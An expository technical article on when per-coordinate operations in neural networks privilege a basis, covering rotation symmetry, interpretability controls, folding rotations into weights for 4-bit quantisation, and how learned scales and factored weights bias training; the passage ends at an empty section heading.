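# Per-coordinate operations beyond activation functions that privilege a basis

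## What it means for a layer to privilege a basis

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. One can picture each entry in a list as a position along its own axis. For much of the computation, another set of axes would work equally well. However, some operations act on each entry separately, which can tie the computation to particular axes. Researchers call a set of axes a *privileged basis* if the architecture or the training process treats it differently from a random set.

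The best-known cause of a privileged basis is the activation function, a nonlinear function that a layer applies to each entry. Modern networks contain many other per-coordinate operations: gates that multiply individual entries, diagonal state matrices in recurrent models, learned scales for each channel, dropout masks that delete random entries during training, rules that keep only the largest few entries, and routers that send each input to a few "expert" subnetworks. Whether these also privilege a basis matters for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, because much of that work assigns meanings to individual entries.

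### Vectors, axes and rotations

A vector is a list of numbers, and a hidden vector is one that a layer passes on inside the network. The hidden vector (1, 2) is the point one step along the first axis and two along the second. These two axes form the basis. A rotation turns the space about its centre without changing lengths or angles, so the same information appears as different numbers. A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs, and its matrix is the table of those weights.

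If one linear layer produces the hidden vector (1, 2), a second linear layer that adds the two entries outputs 3. Rotating the hidden vector by about 53 degrees, which sends (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b), turns it into (−1, 2). Changing the second layer's weights from 1 and 1 to −0.2 and 1.4 undoes the rotation, so the output is still 0.2 + 2.8 = 3. The same new weights work for every input x because W₂R⁻¹RW₁x = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the two layers' matrices, R is the rotation and R⁻¹ is its inverse. The first layer's matrix becomes RW₁ and the second's becomes W₂R⁻¹, so the rotated network still consists of two linear layers. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, conclude that a single entry in such a network could represent any feature while the outputs stayed the same.

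Adding ReLU between the layers removes this freedom. ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows what happens to two hidden vectors in both versions of the network.

| Step | First hidden vector | Second hidden vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original axes | (1, 2) | (0.4, 2.8) |
| Output, with or without ReLU | 3 | 3.2 |
| Rotated axes | (−1, 2) | (−2, 2) |
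| Output without ReLU, rotation undone | 3 | 3.2 |
| Rotated axes, after ReLU | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Output with ReLU, rotation undone | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The original network gives the two vectors different outputs. After the rotation, ReLU maps both to (0, 2), so no change to the second layer or any later one can restore the difference.

ReLU still allows the entries to be reordered and scaled up by positive factors, because the next layer's weights can be reordered or scaled down to match. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that these are the only invertible linear changes on one side of a ReLU that a linear map on the other side can compensate for. Without an activation function, a linear map can compensate for any invertible linear change. The same kind of calculation determines which other operations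 neighbouring weights can absorb.

Brown and colleagues tested whether later layers could learn to compensate for a rotation, using a small image classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated the values entering a layer's activation function, froze that layer, retrained everything after it, and then moved on to the next layer. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. In a similar test, Godfrey and colleagues found that accuracy fell much less when they reordered and stretched the entries instead of rotating them.

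Different training runs can put different things on the same fixed axes. When Brown and colleagues paired up the units of separately trained networks under the best reordering they could find, the correlation stayed far from perfect and hardly improved as they widened the network to 32 times its original size. Many different bases work, even though an arbitrary rotation ruins the network.

### Three separate questions

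The notion comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), whose *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* was part of the AI company Anthropic's work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They wrote that a privileged basis arises when something in the architecture, such as ReLU, encourages features to line up with the axes. In a transformer, they said, the tokens, the attention patterns and the inner activations of the MLP layers (the feed-forward layers that contain the activation function) have a privileged basis. They said the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, has none, because rotating every matrix that touches it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

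"Encourages" can refer to three properties, and a layer can have some without the others. First, the function may fix the axes, meaning that nobody could rotate them without changing what the network computes or the form of its layers. We can check this with algebra before any training. Second, training may favour the axes. This is most interesting where the function leaves them free, since the optimiser, the noise or a penalty in the loss may still single them out. Third, the units on those axes may be interpretable. A unit is one entry, considered as something that might have a meaning, and it is interpretable if one recognisable concept or role describes both its activity and the effect of changing it.

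Suppose a layer has two units, and its inputs include a, which measures how French a text is, and b, which measures how much the text is about dogs. One unit computes ReLU(a + b) and the other computes ReLU(a − b). ReLU privileges the basis formed by these units, but neither unit represents French or dogs alone, because each depends on both inputs.

Conversely, hidden units can be meaningful even when no basis is privileged. An engineer could write a small weather model with two linear layers by hand, so that the first hidden entry is temperature and the second is humidity. If a colleague rotates the hidden vector and undoes the rotation in the second layer, the forecasts stay identical, but each unit now mixes the two quantities. The original units were meaningful because of the weights the engineer chose, and the model can compute the same function with weights that don't separate temperature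 from humidity.

Training can also favor some axes over others even when the function does not. For example, the loss of a linear network might include a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden entries. The penalty for the vector (5, 0) is then 5. The rotation used above turns this vector into (3, 4), for which the penalty is 7, although the outputs are the same once the second layer compensates. Something similar seems to happen in real transformers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied outlier coordinates in a vector for which the architecture favors no basis.

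Axes that training favours need not be meaningful. Suppose French text and dogs mostly occur together in the training data. With one axis per concept, the usual hidden vector is (1, 1) and the penalty is 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the vector to about (1.41, 0) and lowers the penalty to about 1.41, so the penalty favours a unit that responds to both concepts.

Experiments have to establish how often fixed axes attract a trained network's representations. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests this with new activation functions whose special directions differ from the ordinary coordinate axes. After training, the activations cluster around the new directions only. This is better evidence than a pattern on the usual axes, which some unnoticed part of the training set-up might have caused. The paper does not include a comparison with functions that single out no directions,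 which *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) takes up.

If the axes are free, we would expect their orientations to be unrelated across separate training runs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports this for residual streams in a 64-dimensional toy model and in Pythia-70m, a small open language model with 512 dimensions. The rotation relating one run to another was statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random one. However, a test on the whole rotation could miss a few special coordinates, so the result does not rule out the outliers.

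### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", but there is no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, and admit that this is slightly circular. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of hidden vectors, and a hidden vector as the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength.

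A polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated features, may simply reflect a mismatch between feature directions and the units' axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features that each have their own axis. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, although the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Researchers disagree about how much polysemanticity there is. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought that units matching clean features were rare in large language models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 proposal by Cammarata that much of the apparent mixing comes from units generalising across related patterns.

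In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. The smallest case stores two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1, in the single number h = a − b. Reading a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and both are read as 0. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both are present in one input in 10,000. By contrast, Shi and colleagues show that a purely linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Superposition can occur with or without a privileged basis, but because the features outnumber the units, they cannot each have their own unit, even on axes that the function fixes.

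A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions. From an activation vector x it computes f = g(W(x − c) + d), where W is a learned matrix, c and d are learned offsets, g is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and f has many more entries than x. A second matrix rebuilds x from f, and the autoencoder is trained to rebuild x accurately with few nonzero entries in f. The learned directions can point anywhere, so the method also suits vectors without a privileged basis. However, the entries of f are not necessarily the original network's own features. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, autoencoders with some weights kept at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

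Raw units are not always the poorer choice, either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject–verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 inner MLP units reproduced the behaviour almost completely, a set as compact as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. Sets built from the entries of the MLP's output were about 100 times larger than sets built from its inner activations. The paper suggests that this is because the elementwise nonlinearity privileges the inner axes and not those of the output. This is plausible, but inner activations and outputs are different vectors with different numbers of entries, so the factor of 100 does not measure the effect of the axes alone.

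### The random-rotation control

To test whether a layer's native axes are special, one can compute a measure on them, such as the number of units that match a known concept. One then multiplies the same hidden vectors by a random rotation and computes the measure again, ideally for many rotations. The rotated vectors carry exactly the same information, so any difference in the score comes from the choice of axes. If the score does not change, the native axes are not special by that measure.

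*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compares the images that most strongly activate a single unit in a handwritten-digit network with the images whose activations lie furthest along a random direction. Both sets looked coherent, and the paper concludes that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting the network.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score, rather than visual impression, to judge whether a unit detects a concept. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise places, they marked the image regions where the unit's activity was in its top 0.5%. They compared these with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "lamp" or "wheel". A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap, divided by the combined area of the two regions,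 exceeded 0.04. After a random rotation of the layer's activations, 80% fewer distinct concepts had a detector, and partial rotations produced a gradual decline. Lost information cannot explain the drop, because a next layer could undo the rotation and classify every image exactly as before.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test with and without an activation function. Rotation reduced interpretability in a standard ResNet-50, an image network with ReLU at the end of each block. It did not reduce interpretability in a version they trained without that ReLU, or in ConvNeXt, a later design with no activation function at that point. The number of interpretable units in ConvNeXt rose. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so the number had less room to fall, but the rise in ConvNeXt is hard to explain that way.

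The outcome also depends on the measure and the layer. In a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues summarise, people looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest along directions in the final layer of BERT, a language model. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets from 25 native coordinates and 82% of the sets from 33 random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Because the results for native coordinates and random directions were so similar, a convincing description of a coordinate was not evidence that the coordinate was special.

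The same reasoning applies to ablation, in which an experimenter sets a unit to zero or to its average and measures the change in the output. In the network of two linear layers, no axes are special by construction. Zeroing the first entry of (1, 2) still lowers the output from 3 to 2, and zeroing the second lowers it to 1. Removing almost any other direction would also change the output, as long as the output depends on the hidden vector.

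Comparing neurons with other neurons can show that some matter more than others, but not that neurons are better units than rotated directions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, setting each result against 12 random neurons, with the same number drawn from each layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) comes closer to the comparison needed by using 500 random directions at the same layer as its baseline. If none of them has as large an effect as the direction being tested, the p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

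Comparing a native unit with typical random directions is unfair if the experimenter picked that unit because it was the most influential. A fair comparison applies the same selection to the whole set of native units and to a whole rotated set. In the linear example, deleting the second entry of the rotated vector (−1, 2) changes the output from 3 to 0.2, a larger change than deleting either native unit produces.

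## Which per-coordinate operations can be absorbed into neighbouring weights

We can often use algebra to tell, without training a network, whether an operation fixes the axes of a hidden vector. As in the comparison of the linear and ReLU networks above, we change the coordinates of the hidden vector, then look for new weights in the next layer that restore the output. Operations that look very similar can give different results. For example, multiplying each coordinate by its own fixed number leaves the axes free, but multiplying each by its own input-dependent number usually does not.

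### The test and four cases

Suppose a network computes W₂f(W₁x), where f is an operation between two linear maps whose weights can take any values. Multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix Q changes the coordinates of the hidden vector h = W₁x. The next layer can compensate if some invertible matrix P satisfies f(Qh) = Pf(h) for every h, because replacing W₂ with W₂P⁻¹ then restores the original output. P must be the same for every input because the weights are. The more choices of Q have a matching P, the less f ties the computation to particular axes.

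Suppose f multiplies its input by a fixed diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal. Every invertible Q then has the partner P = DQD⁻¹, because DQ = (DQD⁻¹)D. For example, let D double the first coordinate and leave the second alone, and let Q be the earlier rotation, which sends (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The partner P sends (a, b) to (0.6a − 1.6b, 0.4a + 0.6b). Rotating (1, 2) gives (−1, 2), and scaling the result gives (−2, 2). Scaling (1, 2) first gives (2, 2), which P also sends to (−2, 2). P is not a rotation, but a free weight matrix can absorb any invertible matrix. W₂D is itself a matrix, so replacing W₂ with W₂D removes the separate scaling step from the network. An operation is *foldable* if adjacent weight matrices can absorb it exactly in this way.

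Multiplying the whole vector by a single number c is just as permissive, even if c changes from input to input, provided the change of coordinates does not alter c. Since cQ = Qc, the partner is P = Q. RMSNorm, the normalisation step in many recent language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends on the vector's length. Rotations preserve length, so any rotation can be moved through RMSNorm, but stretching cannot. Suppose Q doubles the first coordinate. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) normalise to the same outputs with or without the doubling, so P would have to leave both of them, and therefore every vector, unchanged. But (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), which points in a different direction even after normalisation. *DOTResize* (2025) handles this by splitting a general invertible matrix into a rotation, which is moved through the normalisation, and a second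 factor, which the weights after the normalisation absorb.

If each coordinate has its own gate, a number computed from the input, then f multiplies h by a diagonal matrix diag(g) that varies with the input. If every gate equals 1 for some input, then P = Q. For all other inputs we need diag(g)Q = Q diag(g). The entry in row i and column j is gᵢqᵢⱼ on the left and qᵢⱼgⱼ on the right, so qᵢⱼ must be zero whenever gᵢ and gⱼ can differ. This leaves only rescalings of individual coordinates. If we can also reorder the weights that produce the gates, so that each gate follows its coordinate, permutations work as well, but nothing else does.

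With gates of (1, 0), for instance, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, 5) both become (1, 0). After the rotation, these vectors are (−1, 2) and (−3.4, 3.8), and the gates turn them into (−1, 0) and (−3.4, 0). The next layer would have to give both the same output, and a linear layer can do that only if its weights on the first coordinate are zero.

A gate privileges a basis only if its values vary independently across coordinates. If the gate values are (2, 1) on one input and (4, 2) on another, and always keep that ratio, the gate equals a fixed diagonal matrix times an input-dependent scalar, so it does not privilege a basis.

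If a group of coordinates shares one gate, gᵢ and gⱼ are always equal within the group, so the same equation allows qᵢⱼ to be nonzero there. It then permits any rotation within the group. In a transformer, for example, each attention head takes a weighted sum of "value" vectors, one for each token it can attend to, and the weight on a token multiplies every coordinate of that token's value vector. The matrix that produces a head's values and the matrix applied to the head's output can therefore absorb any invertible change of coordinates between them.

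| Operation | Allowed changes Q | Partner P | Example in a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed diagonal matrix D | Any invertible matrix | DQD⁻¹ | Learned gain after normalisation |
| One scalar for the whole vector | Any invertible matrix that leaves the scalar unchanged | Q | RMSNorm without its gain, which allows rotations |
| A separate, independently varying gate for each coordinate | Permutations and rescalings | Q | Gated MLP |
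| One gate for each group of coordinates | Any invertible matrix within each group | Q | Attention weights acting on a head's values |

The test assumes a free weight matrix on each side of the operation, which real networks don't always have. Many language models encode a token's position with RoPE, which splits each head's query and key vectors (the vectors whose dot products determine the attention weights) into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the position. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Local Variance Optimality Is Not Enough* that if every pair turns at a different rate, the only rotations of a single head that commute with RoPE are separate rotations within the pairs. *QuantMLA* (2026) shows that scaling both coordinates of a key pair by the same factor also works, provided that the matching query pair is scaled by the inverse.

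*FPTQuant* (2025) folds scaled rotations of this kind into the query and key matrices, but cannot do so in models that place an RMSNorm with a learned gain between those matrices and RoPE. The gain D turns a rotation Q into DQD⁻¹, which in general is not a rotation and does not commute with RoPE. So even a fixed diagonal matrix can restrict the choice of axes if there is no adjacent weight matrix to absorb it.

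### Depth and time

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Suppose it also multiplies the input by a fixed diagonal matrix D, so that hₗ₊₁ = Dhₗ + Vₗφ(Uₗhₗ). Here Uₗ reads from the vector at layer l, φ is the layer's nonlinear function, and Vₗ writes the result back. The skip path has no free weight matrix that could absorb D.

We can absorb D by measuring each coordinate in units that change with depth. Define zₗ = D⁻ˡhₗ. Substituting gives zₗ₊₁ = zₗ + D⁻⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾Vₗφ(UₗDˡzₗ). The reading matrix absorbs Dˡ, the writing matrix absorbs D⁻⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, and the skip connection becomes a plain addition. For example, if D halves the second coordinate at every layer, a value of 4 in the original network falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5. In the new network it stays at 4, and the weight that reads it at layer 3 is one eighth of its original size. Once D is gone, we can also rotate the vector, as long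 as we use the same rotation at every layer. All of this requires that each layer has its own U and V, and that no RMSNorm comes before the reading matrix, because zₗ and hₗ have different lengths.

In a recurrent network, the same equation applies across time steps instead of layers. A simple memory follows hₜ₊₁ = Dhₜ + Bxₜ, with the same D and B at every step. Changing the units at each step to absorb D would turn B into D⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾B, which depends on t, so the network would no longer use the same weights throughout. If the coordinates stay fixed over time, a change of basis Q turns D into QDQ⁻¹. When D has diagonal entries 0.9 and 0.5, the earlier rotation produces a matrix with 0.644 and 0.756 on the diagonal and 0.192 off it, so the two coordinates now feed into each other at every step.

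### Folding the gain and rotating the residual stream

The skip connections of an ordinary transformer apply no scale, so the same rotation can be used throughout the residual stream. The matrices that write to the stream, including the token embeddings, absorb the rotation, and the matrices that read from it absorb the inverse. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that these changes leave the output of a transformer with RMSNorm unchanged.

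A learned gain α multiplies each coordinate after RMSNorm. Before rotation, this gain is folded into the matrices that read the normalised vector, so each such matrix W becomes W diag(α). Jokar (2026) notes in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* that all of these matrices need this change before the gain is reset to 1. The gain would not block the rotation anyway, because it is a fixed diagonal matrix, but removing it lets the normalised vector rotate along with the residual stream.

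Older transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, turning (1, 2, 6) into (−2, −1, 3). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this rules out arbitrary rotations because it singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. But subtracting the mean is linear, so the matrices that write to the stream can do it in advance. LayerNorm then reduces to RMSNorm, up to a constant factor.

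SliceGPT uses this freedom to shrink models. It rotates the stream so that the first coordinates carry most of the variation in the activations, then deletes the last ones. When Ashkboos and colleagues instead deleted the rows or columns with the smallest norms without rotating first, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose into the thousands after a few deletions. With the rotation, deleting 25% of the coordinates raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2 70B from 3.32 to 4.60. The smaller model kept 96% of the original's accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks, or 99% after brief retraining. Generating text with it on 24 GB graphics cards took 64% of the original compute.

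SliceGPT found that the best rotation differs from block to block, but a plain skip connection requires every block to use the same one. It therefore inserts a matrix into the skip connection to convert one block's coordinates into the next block's. No neighbouring weights can absorb this matrix, so the model must multiply by it at run time. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) also gives each layer its own rotation, but it replaces the full conversion matrix with a low-rank approximation, so the computation grows linearly with the width of the stream rather than quadratically.

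### Rotations in four-bit models

The most common use of these rotations is quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A typical 4-bit scheme divides the largest absolute value in a group of numbers by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every number in the group to the nearest multiple of that step. For the vector (7, 0.4) the step is 1, so 0.4 rounds to 0. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives about (4.67, 5.23), for which the step is about 0.75. Rounding this and rotating back gives about (6.87, 0.53), so the small entry is roughly preserved.

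The effect is larger for long vectors with a few extreme entries. In an activation matrix from a real model, Jokar found that the largest entry was 28 times the root mean square before a rotation and 5 times after it. He equates this reduction with about 2.5 extra bits of precision.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies rotations throughout the network, and whether each one can be folded into the weights follows from the four cases. It first folds in the gain, which lets it fold in a rotation of the residual stream. It also folds in a rotation of each head's values, because the attention weight is the same for every coordinate in the head. Three other rotations have to happen at run time. The first acts on the inner vector of the gated MLP, where each coordinate has its own gate, so the rotation has to come after the gating and before the next matrix. The second mixes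 the outputs of different attention heads and has to come after the weighted sums, because each head has its own attention weights. The third acts on the queries and keys, where RoPE prevents a rotation of the whole head from being folded into the weights.

The run-time rotations are Hadamard matrices, whose entries differ only in sign. For a vector of 4,096 entries, an ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 16.8 million multiplications, while a fast Hadamard transform takes about 49,000 additions and subtractions.

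Quantizing weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits with QuaRot raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2 70B from 3.32 to 3.79 and lowered its average accuracy on six tasks from 77.1% to 76.0%. LLaMA-2 7B lost more accuracy, falling from 69.8% to 65.6%. On a single transformer block, processing a prompt was up to 3.33 times faster, and memory use during generation fell by a factor of 3.89. Ashkboos and colleagues also compare QuaRot with SmoothQuant, which rescales channels but does not rotate them. With simple rounding of the weights, the 7B model's perplexity was 83.1 with SmoothQuant and 8.4 with QuaRot, against 5.5 for the original model.

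All folded rotations give the same network output before quantisation, but the choice of rotation affects the quantised network because rounding is a per-coordinate operation that most rotations do not commute with. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations on LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, and average accuracy differed by 13 percentage points between the best and worst. They then trained the foldable rotations to minimise the quantised model's loss while keeping the original weights frozen. The quantised model reached 64.0% accuracy with the stored keys and values also in 4 bits, compared with 66.9% for the unquantised model.

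Later work has mostly kept this division between folded and run-time rotations but changed how the rotations are chosen. *PrismQuant* (2026) applies the division to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, folding the rotations for the residual stream and the values and applying one at run time inside the MLP. *SpectrumQuant* (Haldar, 2026) calculates rotations directly from activation statistics. This method is competitive with the best existing ones and uses less than a third of the GPU memory needed to learn the rotations.

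A rotation that can be folded into the weights without adding run-time computation is not always useful. Wang and colleagues replaced QuaRot's run-time rotation of queries and keys with rotations inside the RoPE pairs, the only kind that commutes with RoPE. Perplexity rose on all four models, by between 0.05 and 1.33. On Llama-3.2-3B it was 10.11 with the full rotation, 10.60 with the pairwise one and 10.58 with none. A pairwise rotation can spread an extreme value over only two coordinates, whereas the full rotation spreads it over the whole head.

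Whether rotation helps also depends on the number format. NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, gives every 16 numbers their own scale, so an outlier reduces the precision of only the 15 others in its group. *BiLoCo* (2026) found that rotation made NVFP4 quantisation of Llama-3-8B worse, and attributes this to the rotation spreading outliers into other groups. The test covered one model and one random seed, but the result is consistent with released models. According to Jokar, developers do not mention rotation for the models they have released with NVFP4 activations, and the leading mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 do not use it.

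### Foldable operations can still affect training

Folding an operation into neighbouring weights preserves the function computed by a network with fixed weights, but the operation can still affect training. Suppose a layer multiplies a coordinate by a fixed scale d and then by a trainable weight v, so the effective weight is w = dv. If the gradient of the loss with respect to w is G, gradient descent with learning rate η changes v by −ηdG, and so changes w by −ηd²G. With d = 3, the effective weight moves nine times as fast as it would without the scale, although both networks can compute the same functions.

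Training can also make a transformer's activations favour particular axes when the trained network doesn't depend on them. Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter transformer whose RMSNorm had one gain for the whole vector, so nothing in its function favoured any residual axes. Rotating the trained model changed its test loss of about 3.02 by much less than the variation between random seeds. Yet the activations had far more extreme values on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones.

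### Replacing a function to test for cause

In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, George Bird tests whether the axes that a function fixes shape what a network learns. He trains two networks that differ only in whether the function fixes the axes. One applies tanh to each coordinate. The other replaces a vector x with tanh(‖x‖)x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is its length. The two functions agree on vectors that lie along an axis but differ elsewhere. For example, elementwise tanh turns (2, 1) into about (0.96, 0.76), which points in a different direction, while the other function gives about (0.87, 0.44) and keeps the direction the same.

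The replacement multiplies the whole vector by one number that depends only on its length, so the neighbouring weights can absorb any rotation. With elementwise tanh, they can absorb only permutations and sign flips.

Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR images. The layer he examined had 18 units and came before any activation function, so the pattern could not have come from an activation function squashing the values there. He avoided classification because output units that stand for separate classes would introduce their own special axes.

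To look for clusters, he took each pair of axes, selected the hidden vectors with more than 75% of their length in the plane of those axes, and projected them onto it. In the networks with elementwise tanh, these vectors gathered into narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals between them, and the number of projected points rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 at the end. With the rotation-symmetric function, the number stayed near 2,000 and the vectors spread out more smoothly. A vector close to one axis can count in 17 different planes, so these are not counts of images, but the hundredfold difference is still striking. Leaky ReLU, which does not flatten large values as tanh does, gave a similar contrast with its own rotation-symmetric counterpart.

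The rotation-symmetric networks also sometimes formed clusters. In a deeper version with three hidden layers, most of these clusters lay away from the axes, although one of the five networks looked slightly aligned with them. Bird attributes the faint alignments to his plotting method, which repeatedly covers the regions around the chosen axes. The alignments also appeared when he measured the same networks along rotated axes, which supports this explanation.

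Part of the result follows from symmetry alone. If the starting weights have no preferred direction and the optimiser treats all directions alike, a network with the rotation-symmetric function is exactly as likely to learn one set of hidden vectors as any rotated copy of it, so it cannot systematically favour the standard axes. The same argument applies to *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, where Bird moved the function's special directions and the representations moved with them. With plain gradient descent, any alignment must rotate when those directions are rotated.

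The experiments show whether the network aligns with the special directions and how strongly, which symmetry does not guarantee. The alignment can be quite uneven. In one network with 24 units and 48 special directions, up to about 90% of the data gathered around the special directions in some planes, while in many others almost none did.

Besides removing the preferred axes, the replacement makes each output coordinate depend on the others. Elementwise tanh turns (3, 0.1) into about (0.995, 0.100), while the rotation-symmetric version gives about (0.995, 0.033), because the large entry now shrinks the small one. Some of the difference in clustering could come from this dependence. The Leaky ReLU comparison makes saturation a less likely explanation, but it cannot rule out every effect of the dependence between coordinates.

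## Per-channel scaling and the Adam optimiser

Many layers multiply each channel (one coordinate across the whole sequence or image) by its own learned scale. After training, an adjacent matrix can absorb this scale, so it does not tie the trained function to a particular basis. During training, however, the scale is a separate parameter with its own updates. The Adam optimiser also adapts the step size for each weight separately. Either the scaling or Adam can therefore make training favour the coordinate axes, even when the function does not distinguish them from other directions.

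### Learned scales during training

The gain in LayerNorm and RMSNorm multiplies each normalised coordinate and usually starts at 1. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, subtracts a channel's mean over a batch of training examples, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale. After training it uses fixed averages for the mean and standard deviation, so the step can be merged into a neighbouring layer. LayerScale, designed for deep image transformers, scales each channel of a layer's output before the skip connection adds it to the input. Its scales start near zero, so each layer contributes little at first.

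Suppose a coordinate passes through a trainable scale γ and then a weight v, so the effective weight is w = γv. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, gradient descent with learning rate η changes γ by −ηGv and v by −ηGγ. For small η, the effective weight therefore changes by −ηG(γ² + v²). Training the scale, rather than fixing it, adds the v² term, which makes large weights move faster than small ones.

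Learned per-channel scales make training depend on the axes. For example, if two coordinates have scales of 1, weights (2, 0) and gradient (1, 1), a gradient step changes the effective weights by −η(5, 1). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees and the scales again start at 1, the weights become about (1.41, 1.41) and the gradient (0, 1.41). The change is then −η(0, 4.24), or −η(3, 3) in the original axes. The two networks compute the same function before the step but not after it. Without the scales, both changes would be −η(1, 1) in the original axes.

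### Weight decay on a scale and its weight

Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, typically by adding a multiple of their squares to the loss. If w = uv and weight decay applies to both factors, the penalty is proportional to (u² + v²)/2. Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative, this expression is at least |uv| = |w|, with equality when |u| = |v| = √|w|. For w = 9, it equals 41 with factors of 1 and 9, but 9 with factors of 3 and 3.

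Weight decay on w would give a penalty of w²/2 for each weight, so the weight vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) would both have a penalty of 12.5. Weight decay on the factors gives them penalties of 5 and 7. Factoring each weight turns a penalty that doesn't depend on the choice of axes into one that favours sparse weights, as an explicit L1 penalty does.

In a real layer, one scale usually applies to a whole column of weights, those that read a given coordinate. The same argument gives a minimum penalty equal to the column's length. Two columns of length 1 have a total penalty of 2, while a single column of length 1.41 has the same total squared weight but a penalty of only 1.41, so the lowest-penalty way to use fewer weights is to stop using whole coordinates.

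The argument holds only if weight decay applies to both factors, but many training recipes exempt normalisation gains. Training can then make v small and γ large. With v = 0.1 and γ = 90, the product is still 9 but the penalty is only 0.005, so it hardly restrains the product. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, also applies the decay separately from the gradient, so its solutions need not minimise this penalised loss.

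### Sparse solutions without a penalty

Factored weights can lead to sparse solutions even without weight decay. This is usually studied in a diagonal linear network, which predicts a weighted sum of its inputs and builds each coefficient from its own pair of parameters. Suppose each coefficient is a product uv, and the model must fit one example with input (2, 1) and target 2. Many coefficient vectors fit perfectly, including (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4). Ordinary linear regression trained by gradient descent from zero moves along the input's direction and ends at (0.8, 0.4), the shortest solution.

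If the two factors of each coefficient start equal, the coefficient grows at a rate proportional to both its input and its current size. The first coefficient's exponential growth rate is therefore twice the second's. When both start at 0.0001, the first grows about 10,000-fold while the second grows about 100-fold, and training ends near (0.995, 0.010). When both start at 0.1, training ends near (0.85, 0.29), which is much less sparse.

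*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth et al., 2020) proves a general version. It writes each coefficient as β = u² − v² and starts every u and v at the same value α, so all coefficients start at zero. If gradient descent with very small steps reaches zero training error, it finds the solution with the smallest sum of α²q(β/α²) over the coordinates, where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2). For large α, q(z) is close to z²/4, so training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For very small α, each coefficient contributes roughly 2|β| log(1/α) to the sum, so training finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is often sparse. Because the logarithm grows slowly, α may have to be extremely small before this approximation is accurate.

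*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) later proved that the noise from training on randomly chosen examples acts like a smaller starting value and leads to sparser solutions. These theorems concern linear models with a separate pair of parameters for each input. They show that a per-coordinate product can favour axes on its own, but not how strongly a normalisation gain does so in a large transformer.

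### Scales computed from the input

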